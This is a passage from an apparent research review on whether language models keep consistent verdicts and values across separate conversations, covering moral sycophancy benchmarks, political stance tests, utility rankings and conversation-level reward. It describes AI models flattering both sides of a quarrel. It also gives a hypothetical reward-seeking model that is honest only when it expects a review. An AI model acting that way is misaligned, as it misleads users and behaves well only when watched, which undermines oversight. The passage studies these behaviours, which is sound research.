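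Now suppose a later review might compare the two chats and, if the model contradicted itself, deduct 1 point from a score that belongs to neither chat. The on-episode reward-seeker ignores the review. The beyond-episode one tells both people the truth if it thinks the chance of a review is above 20 per cent, and otherwise flatters them both. It is consistent only to avoid the penalty, so it would stop being consistent if there were no reviewers.

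| What drives the model | Does it care about other chats? | Do Ana and Ben get the same verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of judging by the facts | No | Yes |
| Reward in the current chat | No | No |
| Reward in all chats, with no review | Yes | No |
| Reward in all chats, with a likely review | Yes | Yes |
| A wish to turn users against their friends | Yes | Possibly |

A model with the habit in the top row tells Ben that he owes £200 because the facts support that conclusion. It doesn't need to care what Ana heard or whether Ben ever comes back. The model in the bottom row might tell both of them that Ben has behaved unforgivably, if it judged that this would do the most damage. Its values would be bad, but they would meet every condition for coherence.

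Scoring each interaction separately therefore doesn't support step 5 of the argument against coherent values. A model can have consistent principles whether or not short-sighted training produces short-sighted motives. For people who worry about AI systems pursuing plans of their own, a model that applies the same principles in every conversation but has no goals beyond the current one may even be safer.

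## Do current models take the same stance in separate conversations?

To test whether a trained model gives Ana and Ben the same verdict, someone has to describe the quarrel to it from each side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ELEPHANT* with real quarrels from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault.

### One quarrel told from both sides

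Cheng and colleagues chose 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. In one original, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse her mother help after the mother told her that she knew nothing. In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Each version went to the model in a separate conversation, with an instruction to answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", using the forum's abbreviations. The score for moral sycophancy is the share of pairs in which the model clears both narrators:

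score = (1/N) · Σᵢ c(pᵢ) · c(pᵢ′)

Here N is the number of pairs, pᵢ is an original post, pᵢ′ is its retelling, and c is 1 if the model clears the narrator and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only when the model clears the narrator in both versions. A model that tossed a coin for every verdict would score about 25 per cent.

The tests ran from March to September 2025. On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15 per cent, GPT-5 in 22 per cent and GPT-4o in 40 per cent. The seven models with public weights ranged from 49 to 68 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected if each verdict were decided by a coin flip.

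A score of 15 per cent doesn't mean that the other 85 per cent of verdicts agreed. A model that blamed every narrator would score zero, even though it would side with Ben when Ana asked and with Ana when Ben asked. A model that gave no verdicts would also score zero, and two of the models that Cheng and colleagues trained to be less sycophantic scored zero but gave no verdict on most posts. The forced choice can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that judged nobody to be at fault would have to clear both narrators. The forum's readers had picked a side in these quarrels, though.

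When the models answered in their own words, they validated both narrators in 60 per cent of pairs. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because a model can tell Ana that her annoyance is understandable, tell Ben that nobody likes to miss a weekend away, and still tell them both that Ben owes £200.

Some of the effect may come from the one-sided account in each post rather than from the user's involvement in the quarrel. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel, the rate fell only from 40 to 35 per cent for GPT-4o and from 68 to 64 per cent for Llama-3-8B, and rose from 67 to 68 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The rewritten posts still gave only one party's account. If that is enough to sway these models, sycophancy in the strict sense, endorsing a view because it is the user's, explains only a small part of their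 scores.

### What the retellings left out

GPT-4o's retellings often changed the facts as well as the narrator. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a project from early 2026, Wang found that 52 per cent of the retellings had lost important details. A model that judged neither narrator in such a pair to be at fault may have been right both times, given the facts it had.

When Wang kept only the faithful retellings, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Experiments with prompt wording also confirmed that some of the sycophancy was genuine, particularly where the model was already uncertain about the verdict. This fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which reward shifts a policy most easily when the policy doesn't strongly favour either answer.

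Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers. R1 cleared both narrators in 49 per cent of pairs, against 66 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Reasoning may help a model consider the absent party, as Wang suggests, but DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 differently from the same base model, so the improvement could also come from the training. R1's written reasoning also showed that one-word verdicts can hide different behaviours.

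### The same model on a website and through an API

The most recent results come from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In May 2026 they gave 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs to four newer models, both through the API, which programmers use, and through the company's consumer website. The figures show how often each model cleared both narrators.

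| Model | Through the API | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The API figures show no general improvement over 2025. Gemini's rate was slightly lower than the earlier Gemini model's, OpenAI's was about the same as GPT-5's, and the rates for Claude and DeepSeek were higher. These comparisons are rough because the models differ in size as well as age. Klem and Peters also kept written reasoning off or low wherever they could control it, which may have raised the rates if Wang is right that written reasoning helps.

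The gap between the two columns bears more directly on the cause. Websites add standing instructions and other features that the API leaves out, and Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these made the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because they put each post to the website three times, in fresh conversations, and 91 per cent of pairs got the same classification every time. If each company runs the same weights behind its website and its API, then something other than the weights can double or halve how often a model sides with both parties. Most researchers test models through the API, but Ana and Ben would use the website.

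A model that does well on this test may do badly on others. Klem and Peters point out that Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims.

### Equal help for opposite sides

A consistent model sometimes has to write opposite things. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* uses 1,350 pairs of political prompts, in which two users want the same kind of help from opposing positions. One might ask for an essay in favour of rent control and the other for one against it. The test requires the model to help both users equally well, but not to give a single verdict on rent control.

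The model wouldn't contradict itself by writing the two opposing essays, because both are performative in Askell and colleagues' sense. In each, it follows the same rule of helping people make their case, whichever side they are on. ELEPHANT also requires different words for different users, because a model with one view of a quarrel has to tell one narrator "not at fault" and the other "at fault". Text similarity would therefore be a poor test of consistency.

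It is harder to judge whether two replies are equally good than whether they reach the same verdict. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and checked it against GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4, where GPT-5 passed some pairs that Claude marked as uneven. In some of these pairs, one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did little more than call the issue complex. In others, one side got deeper arguments, more evidence and a clearer structure.

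A completely sycophantic model could get full marks on Anthropic's test, because it would write both essays with the same enthusiasm. It would also clear both narrators of wrongdoing in every ELEPHANT pair. A high score for even-handed help is therefore little evidence of stable verdicts, and vice versa.

### Other wordings and other languages

Most studies of stable stances keep the issue fixed and change how the question is put. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 24 political issues, such as the war in Ukraine and China's rule over Tibet. They asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they changed the prompt in four ways and counted how often the majority answer changed:

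| Change to the prompt | Stances that changed |
|---|---|
| Put the question in a language of the countries involved | 30 of 126 |
| Add a short argument against the model's stance | 45 of 216 |
| Add a short argument for each side | 37 of 216 |
| Turn the question round | 27 of 216 |

The first row has a smaller total because it covers only 18 issues and seven models. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of the changes altered the stance. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Through all the changes, every model kept the stances that the blockade of Qatar was unjustified and that Palestinians are oppressed.

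Adding an argument of only a sentence or so could change a model's answer. GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy were the main driver of the Arab Spring, but after a brief counterargument about unemployment and corruption, it answered that they were not. Changing an answer in response to a good argument isn't a troubling inconsistency, but this argument can't have contained much that wasn't already in GPT-5's training data.

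Some of the 27 changes may not be conflicts, because reversing a question doesn't always produce its opposite. For example, Alali and colleagues paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about Israelis, and a model could answer yes to both without contradicting itself.

The results for language come closest to the case of Ana and Ben, because a user's language hints at which side they are on. Seven of the disputes involved countries with different languages. In 37 per cent of those cases, a model's stance reversed from one language to the other. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Siding with the user would produce this pattern, but so would pretraining. Texts in each language mostly support that country's claim, so a model that continues text in the way typical of each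 language would contradict itself before any rater had scored it. Alali and colleagues favour the pretraining explanation.

A single figure for a model's political leaning can hide this kind of variation. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, which turns answers to 62 statements into a position on an economic axis and a social one. They sampled 300 versions of the test in 14 languages, with different instructions, answer formats and option orders. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, the language and the answer format all had a significant effect on the result, as did asking the model to reason in its own words before choosing.

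They separate two sources of variation with a standard identity. If C is the measured position and s is a version of the test, then

Var(C) = average over s of Var(C | s) + Var over s of the mean of C given s

The first part of the variance is the randomness that remains when the same prompt is repeated. The second is the effect of changing the prompt. Suppose C is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and two models each endorse a statement half the time overall. One endorses it 50 per cent of the time under either of two wordings. The other endorses it 90 per cent of the time under one wording and 10 per cent under the other. Both have a total variance of 0.25, but for the first model all of it is randomness, while for the second 0.16 comes from the wording. The first model has no settled view, while the second has a fairly settled view for each wording, and the two views conflict.

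An average near the centre is also hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues rotated the answer options so that a model that answered at random or always chose the option in the same place would land at the centre. They therefore warn against reading the smallest models' central positions as moderation.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 political role-plays, each with four stages that pressed the model harder to take a side. In one, the model plays a parent whose daughter captains a sports team, thinks a situation is unfair and is afraid to speak up. On a scale from −100 for entirely conservative to +100 for entirely liberal, the models moved by an average of only 0.6 points between the first stage and the last, and no model moved by more than 8.5. Their commitment to a position rose from 3.1 out of 5 for a plain political question to 4.5 during the role-play.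 But in the later stages, scores for individual values differed more between paraphrased versions of the same scenario.

An average over 20 scenarios can stay the same when individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. Grok's average was slightly right of centre, but its scores varied so widely between scenarios that Khetan and Khetan couldn't statistically distinguish the average from zero. Answers given in character are also partly performative, so a change in them is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a change in a direct answer.

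### Long sessions and memory

A model that starts each chat afresh has no earlier exchanges to shift its answers, but many models now work through sessions that last for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how such a session affects a model's manner. They copied a real programming session of 1,242 turns at 12 points. On each copy, they told the model to set the work aside, asked it an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the questions couldn't influence the session itself. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

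After filler, a model asked for its favourite programming language typically said it had no preferences. After the programming session, it might choose Python and praise the language's quick feedback. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an assistant. Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. The difference usually appeared by the earliest point measured and didn't build up steadily.

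The answers "I have no preferences" and "Python" conflict, so the model's statements about itself are inconsistent. Ding and colleagues measured tone and expressed preferences, and answers to their control questions about plain facts showed almost no change on nearly all models. Their results are therefore not evidence that a long session would change the verdict on Ben's £200.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Claude had written the assistant's side of the main session, so the other models were continuing another model's transcript. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test on 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average difference was only 0.165 points, and five judge models disagreed on whether it was above or below zero. The ranking of the tested models was more consistent than the size of the effect. In an extension from September 2026, Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.2 points,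 GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Fable 5.1 was in between.

A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. But it told them that they had no aesthetic preferences, so a good score afterwards partly shows that they followed an instruction. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary, made little difference, with an average change of −0.03 points across 169 compactions.

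Memory between conversations could also affect stances by giving the model more information about the user, as the user profiles in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment did. If a chatbot remembers that Ben thinks people who fall ill or have to work shouldn't pay for missed trips, his prompt contains that view before he mentions the cottage.

Benchmarks for memory often measure something else. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, built 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions in which a user's opinions on health, politics, values or products develop over time. Some of the changes follow new evidence and others don't. One of their measures, for sessions in which evidence changes the user's mind, is essentially

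accuracy = 1 − (distance between the model's estimate and the user's new belief) / (distance between the user's old and new beliefs)

If a user's confidence in a treatment rises from −0.6 to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the model estimates the new value as 0, the accuracy is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. The formula doesn't include the model's own view of the treatment. A chatbot that follows every change in Ben's opinion could tell him each time that he owes the money, or it could agree with him each time.

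Myakala and colleagues also measured how far models nudged users towards a view without evidence. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old by 2026. The models that personalised their answers most were poor at resisting drift, and those that kept closest to the facts missed genuine changes in users' views. Better memory of the user may therefore make a model's stance somewhat less independent, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the assistant keeps to positions it took in earlier sessions.

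### Before and after training

Nearly all of these tests use finished models, so they can show that a model contradicts itself but not whether the cause was pretraining, imitation, reward or the instructions on a website. To find out what reward training does, researchers would have to run the same test on a model just before and just after that training.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this question. They collected 4,600 posts by ruling and opposition politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported or opposed each one. They worded the question in five ways, asking for example about agreement, support or compatibility. For three open models, they compared the pretrained version with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The figures give the agreement between the five answers, first with all answers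 included and then without neutral and unsure ones.

| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Clear answers, before | Clear answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

Two of the three models became less consistent by the broader measure, but none did when only clear support and opposition counted. The training had made neutral answers much more common. They rose from 3 to 22 per cent of Gemma's answers, so Gemma more often gave a neutral answer to one form of the question and took a side in another, but it didn't contradict itself outright any more often.

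This is evidence against the idea that training after pretraining generally destroys stable stances. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because instruction training combines imitation with learning from preferences. The models are also small. The five questions differ only in form, and none of them indicates which answer the user would like, so a model that had learned to flatter could still answer them consistently.

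Osman and colleagues did find some models that seemed inclined to agree with everyone. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never consistently opposed the posts of any political group, and EuroLLM supported every group's posts more often than it opposed them. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers differed far more between groups. It supported 4 and opposed 17 of 100 posts from Russia's ruling side, but supported 42 and opposed 2 of 100 from the opposition. On the remaining posts, its answers were neutral, unsure or varied between prompts.

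An experiment in *ELEPHANT* tests the effect of training on single prompts more directly. Cheng and colleagues trained models on preferences between answers to everyday dilemmas, each time favouring answers that expressed one value: honesty, responsibility, self-expression or trust. After training, the models less often cleared both parties to a quarrel when each told their own side, and the model trained to favour responsibility did so in only 23 per cent of pairs. The training never compared what a model told the two parties, so favouring the same value across separate dilemmas was enough to reduce conflicting verdicts. The trained models could answer only yes or no, so the method isn't ready for use in a chatbot.

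## Do a model's stated preferences add up to values that guide its actions?

A model that gives Ana and Ben the same verdict meets only the first condition for coherent values. Its stances must also fit together as one ranking of outcomes or one set of principles, and they must guide its actions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that large models' choices come close to forming a single ranking, which is the main evidence against the claim that training on separate conversations can't produce coherent values.

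### One ranking from thousands of separate choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed these two at a time to 23 models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and used the share of answers favouring an outcome to measure how strongly the model preferred it to the other.

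A model's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak, its preferences form a cycle. No ranking fits them, because the kayak would have to be both above and below the parrot. If the model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles on average.

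A cycle appears only when someone compares three conversations, so a grader who sees one at a time can't penalise it. Such graders can even reward a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks the options kayak, horse, parrot. A second ranks them horse, parrot, kayak, and a third ranks them parrot, kayak, horse. Two of the three prefer the kayak to the horse, two prefer the horse to the parrot, and two prefer the parrot to the kayak. If the majority decides which answer scores higher in each chat, the highest-scoring model has cyclic preferences even though every rater is consistent. This is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

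To test whether one ranking fits all of a model's choices, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to match the observed answers as closely as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

Φ turns its argument into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has a utility 1 point higher than y and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the utilities and variances to 8,965 pairs, about 7 per cent of all possible pairs, and then predicted the model's preferences on pairs they had held back.

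For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent when the researchers fitted the same formula to random answers. Cycles made up less than 1 per cent of triples for the largest models. The formula was also more accurate for more capable models, with a correlation of about 0.76 between its accuracy and a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

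The model had no record of its earlier answers when it gave each new one, so this result applies to separate conversations. Any agreement among the answers had to come from the weights and the wording of the prompt. The test is harder than asking about a single quarrel from both sides, in that choices about kayaks, poverty and asteroids all have to fit on one scale. But it is also easier in one way, because the prompts don't reveal who is asking or which answer that person would like. A model could therefore score well here and still side with both Ana and Ben.

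### What happens when the format changes

The order in these choices might come from how the researchers asked for them. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested the *Utility Engineering* finding that GPT-4o implicitly valued lives differently by country and would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

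Mazeika and colleagues allow for indifference, although their prompt doesn't offer it as an answer. They noticed that a model with no clear preference often gives the same letter in whichever order the options appear. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the rankings fit much better.

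That procedure doesn't explain away the result on lives, where GPT-4o had definite leanings on one scale and none on the other. But the neutral answers aren't obviously more sincere. Developers have good reason to train a model to say that all lives count equally, and GPT-4o may have learned to say so while keeping a leaning that appears when it has to choose. Deciding between the two formats would require knowing which better predicts the model's behavior elsewhere.

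Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. *Utility Engineering* reports much greater stability. GPT-4o's rankings remained highly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings, different option labels and prompts full of unrelated programming material. But all of these variations still forced a choice between two outcomes, so they don't show that the ranking would hold for a different kind of question.

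Longer answers are one such change. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred how models rank 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, from their short decisions on everyday dilemmas. They then asked the same models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments on each dilemma, with those based on the most important values first. The rankings from the short decisions correlated only weakly with those from the arguments. Rankings from 5 arguments also differed considerably from those based on 10 or 20. The models were small, and the order of arguments is a rough measure of what a model values, since a writer may begin with whatever is easiest to explain. Still, users who ask for advice usually get several paragraphs, and the single-letter test may be a poor guide to the values reflected in them.

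### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the forced choice and took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*'s list, including policies, personal gains and world events. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers a modest improvement in public health to a pay rise, it should also prefer a larger improvement to the same pay rise. If it instead prefers the pay rise to the larger improvement, but still prefers the larger improvement to the modest one, its preferences form a cycle.

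When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But when they compared each of the seven versions with an unrelated outcome, the share of choices favouring the version rose or stayed level at every step from worst to best in only 59.5 per cent of cases. This figure ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent across 16 model configurations, and Claude Opus 4.6 with written reasoning did best.

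This test is strict because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. The choices mostly moved in the right direction, and a curve that never falls could account for about 93 per cent of their variation. So the models responded to how good an outcome was, but did not keep all seven versions in order.

The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the pay rise produces a flat line, which passes. Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat, so part of its high score may come from choices that didn't depend on the improvements.

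Ajayi and colleagues found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning off, the three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent, from smallest to largest. With reasoning on, they scored 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Reasoning also raised the scores of Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. These results are evidence against the idea that coherence simply grows with capability, though companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

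### Did reward training produce the ranking?

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that per-interaction reward had created it. Mazeika and colleagues tested chat models that had already been trained by imitation, reward or both. They also found that different large models had similar rankings, and suspected that overlapping pretraining data was the reason. If so, the ranking may have existed before reward training.

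Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 before and after its later training. The pretrained version passed their test in 10.1 per cent of cases, against 79.5 per cent for the finished model without reasoning. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they scored the pretrained model by the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B", and the finished one by its actual answers. A slight dip in probability at any step fails the test, but a model that gives the same answer every time can't fail this way. On the looser measure of whether choices followed the general order, the pretrained model did as well as the finished models. The broad ordering of outcomes therefore seems to come from pretraining, at least in GLM-4.5, while the size of the later gain is uncertain.

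Nair and Wang compared pretrained and finished versions of five models. The later training modestly improved agreement between short and long answers, though it didn't reliably make long answers of different lengths agree. Most of the five had learned from comparisons between pairs of replies to the same prompt, and Gemma 2 had learned from a reward model. Neither kind of training compares separate conversations. If training this way generally made a model's values less coherent, agreement between short and long answers should have fallen.

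Training on single questions can also shift a model's whole ranking of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly on about 10,000 pairs of outcomes. On 2,550 new pairs, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The model learned by imitating target answers, without any reward, but it did train on one question at a time. The change spread to new questions because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

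### Does a preferred outcome bring better work?

The third condition is that values guide action. *Utility Engineering* offers some evidence that models meet it. It asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. But naming a painting is still stating a preference, since the model doesn't have to do anything to save it.

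In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested models' actions as well as their stated preferences. They first repeated the forced-choice method on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between political proposals, or between saving lives that differed by nationality, religion or animal species. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, so the new models' rankings were at least as orderly as GPT-4o's.

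They then entered the models in imaginary competitions. A model had to write a persuasive essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's work won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models, which did not see the promise, judged which piece was better.

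If the preferences motivated the model, its writing should have been better when it stood to gain an outcome it ranked highly. The writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check that the quality could change at all:

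| Difference between the prompts | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make its greatest effort or not | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" or called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Telling a model to try harder improved its work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were not already writing as well as they could, and the judges could detect an improvement. But the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Larger differences in utility did not change the result, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

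When the promised outcome was harmful, such as research into weapons aimed at ethnic groups, some models refused, and when they did write, their work was worse. This rules out the explanation that the models ignored the sponsor's promise. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the online post that presents the study, describes a similar effect for a few political proposals that models ranked very low. A harmful or low-ranked outcome can apparently make a model hold back, but a preferred one doesn't make it try harder.

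A model could also have values and still produce this result. One that cares about doing equally good work for everyone would write just as well for a sponsor who saves cockroaches as for one who saves pandas. Anthropic's test of even-handed political help gives high scores for much the same behaviour. The experiment is strong evidence against treating the ranking as a set of desires that drive effort, but weaker evidence against the model having any values. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

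### Replies to the experiment

A commenter under the post objected that earlier research, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), had found preferences that do affect behaviour. Five models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Explaining code tended to get high ratings, and counting to a billion low ones. In separate sessions, the models had to choose between two tasks and do the one they chose. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average. Higher ratings also correlated with better work (0.33 to 0.41).

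*Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that the competition experiment concerns preferences from forced choices between outcomes because other researchers had used those preferences to argue that models have humanlike values. It adds that the experiment keeps the task the same and changes only what the model stands to gain. Nahum and colleagues' ratings compare different tasks, and a rating of motivation may partly be a forecast of how well the model will do. If so, a model would rate counting to a billion low and do it badly because the task is hopeless, whether or not the model dislikes it.

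That answer explains the correlation between ratings and quality well, but the choices less well. A model that rates a task highly in one session and picks it in another has a stable disposition that affects what it does, even if the disposition is only to pick tasks it can do well. Nahum and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the task the same. Telling models that their effort was pointless reliably made their work worse, while encouragement, promises of money and threats had mixed effects. This resembles Zhou and Ackerman's finding that deterring a model is easier than motivating it with a reward.

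Another commenter suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. According to the reply, the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, and the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion.

### Advice follows preferences more closely than effort does

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that models' preferences affected some kinds of behaviour but not others. They tested five frontier models on 72 possible recipients of donations. Rankings from the models' pairwise choices closely matched those the models gave when asked for a whole list (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). When a user asked in separate queries which of two recipients to give money to, the models' advice followed their own rankings very closely (0.94 to 0.98). The models also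 refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low.

Preferences had much weaker effects on the quality of the models' work. The models answered reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference on longer tasks with tools.

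Asking where a user should donate is close to asking which recipient the model prefers, which partly explains why the answers match so strongly. The advice still matters, because a user who follows it gives money to the recipient the model ranks higher. Ana and Ben would also be asking for advice, and a stable preference about what is fair could help them even if it never made the model work harder.

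However, a model's stated preferences may not carry over when it has to act alongside others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their moves in strategic games. The answers suggested a strong concern for the environment in every model and considerable concern for the other player's payoff. The moves reflected less concern for both.

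### What a coherent ranking can establish

The forced-choice results show that a model trained without any comparison between conversations can still give answers that largely fit one scale, but they don't show that the scale reflects what the model cares about. A model could rank all 500 outcomes consistently by always picking the one it expected most people to call better. Those choices would depend on one stable estimate, but the rest of the model's behavior might not depend on it at all.

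## What changes when whole conversations or several sessions are scored together?

Most of the rewards described so far cover a single reply or task. A developer who thinks these short episodes make a model inconsistent can instead give one score to a whole conversation, or to several sessions with the same person. This trajectory-level feedback can favour replies that look poor at first but turn out well. It can also favour replies that set up later rewards in unwanted ways, for example by changing what the user likes.

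### Judging a conversation by how it ends

Suppose Ben asks for help with a message to Ana but doesn't say whether he wants to apologise or argue. The model can write a draft at once or ask which he wants. A rater who sees only that turn may well prefer the draft, even if the question would have led to a better message two turns later. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that raters can't reliably judge such a reply without seeing the rest of the conversation.

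Their method generates two complete conversations from the same starting point and has a judge choose the better one. They tested it on simulated lessons in which one small language model taught a topic to another, which played a student with particular habits, such as learning best through discussion. Google's Gemini chose the better lesson in each pair. For comparison, they trained other teachers on choices between single turns, made with an instruction to consider each turn's effect on the whole lesson. Gemini preferred the conversation-trained teacher's lessons 82 per cent of the time when the teachers had three billion parameters, and 55 per cent of the time when they had 770 million. Because Gemini both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, these figures measure how well each method satisfied Gemini, not how much a real student would learn.

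Another version of the method beat the larger single-turn teacher more than 90 per cent of the time. It doesn't give each conversation a number. Instead it looks for the policy

π* = argmax over π of [ min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′) ]

This is the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival. Such a policy exists even when the judge's preferences form a cycle, as with the kayak, the horse and the parrot, so no set of scores fits them.

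Both versions compare pairs of conversations that have the same opening. Each pair shows two ways Ana's chat could have gone, so the judge never compares her chat with Ben's.

### Crediting a reply with its later effects

A developer can also keep a separate reward for each reply but base it on what the reply leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define it as

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of R(whole conversation)

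R is success at the user's task plus a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user, and the software stops each continuation after a few turns to save computing. If Ben's conversations average 0.5 after an immediate draft and 0.8 after a question, asking the question gets the higher reward.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way for writing, programming and mathematics. On average, it did 18.5 per cent better at the tasks than the best baseline. The baselines included the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. The 18.5 per cent is a relative gain from a low starting point. For example, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent.

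The team also had 201 people write documents with a model's help. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used ordinary models. Participants described the ordinary models as passively agreeing with them, and the trained one as offering useful questions and suggestions. Rewarding later effects may therefore reduce agreement that comes from giving people exactly what they first ask for.

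Scoring whole conversations or several sessions together wouldn't necessarily change the verdict in a quarrel. R measures success by the user's own goal, and if Ben's goal is to hear that he owes nothing, the most successful conversation is one in which the AI tells him so.

### Ratings from people who have seen the outcome

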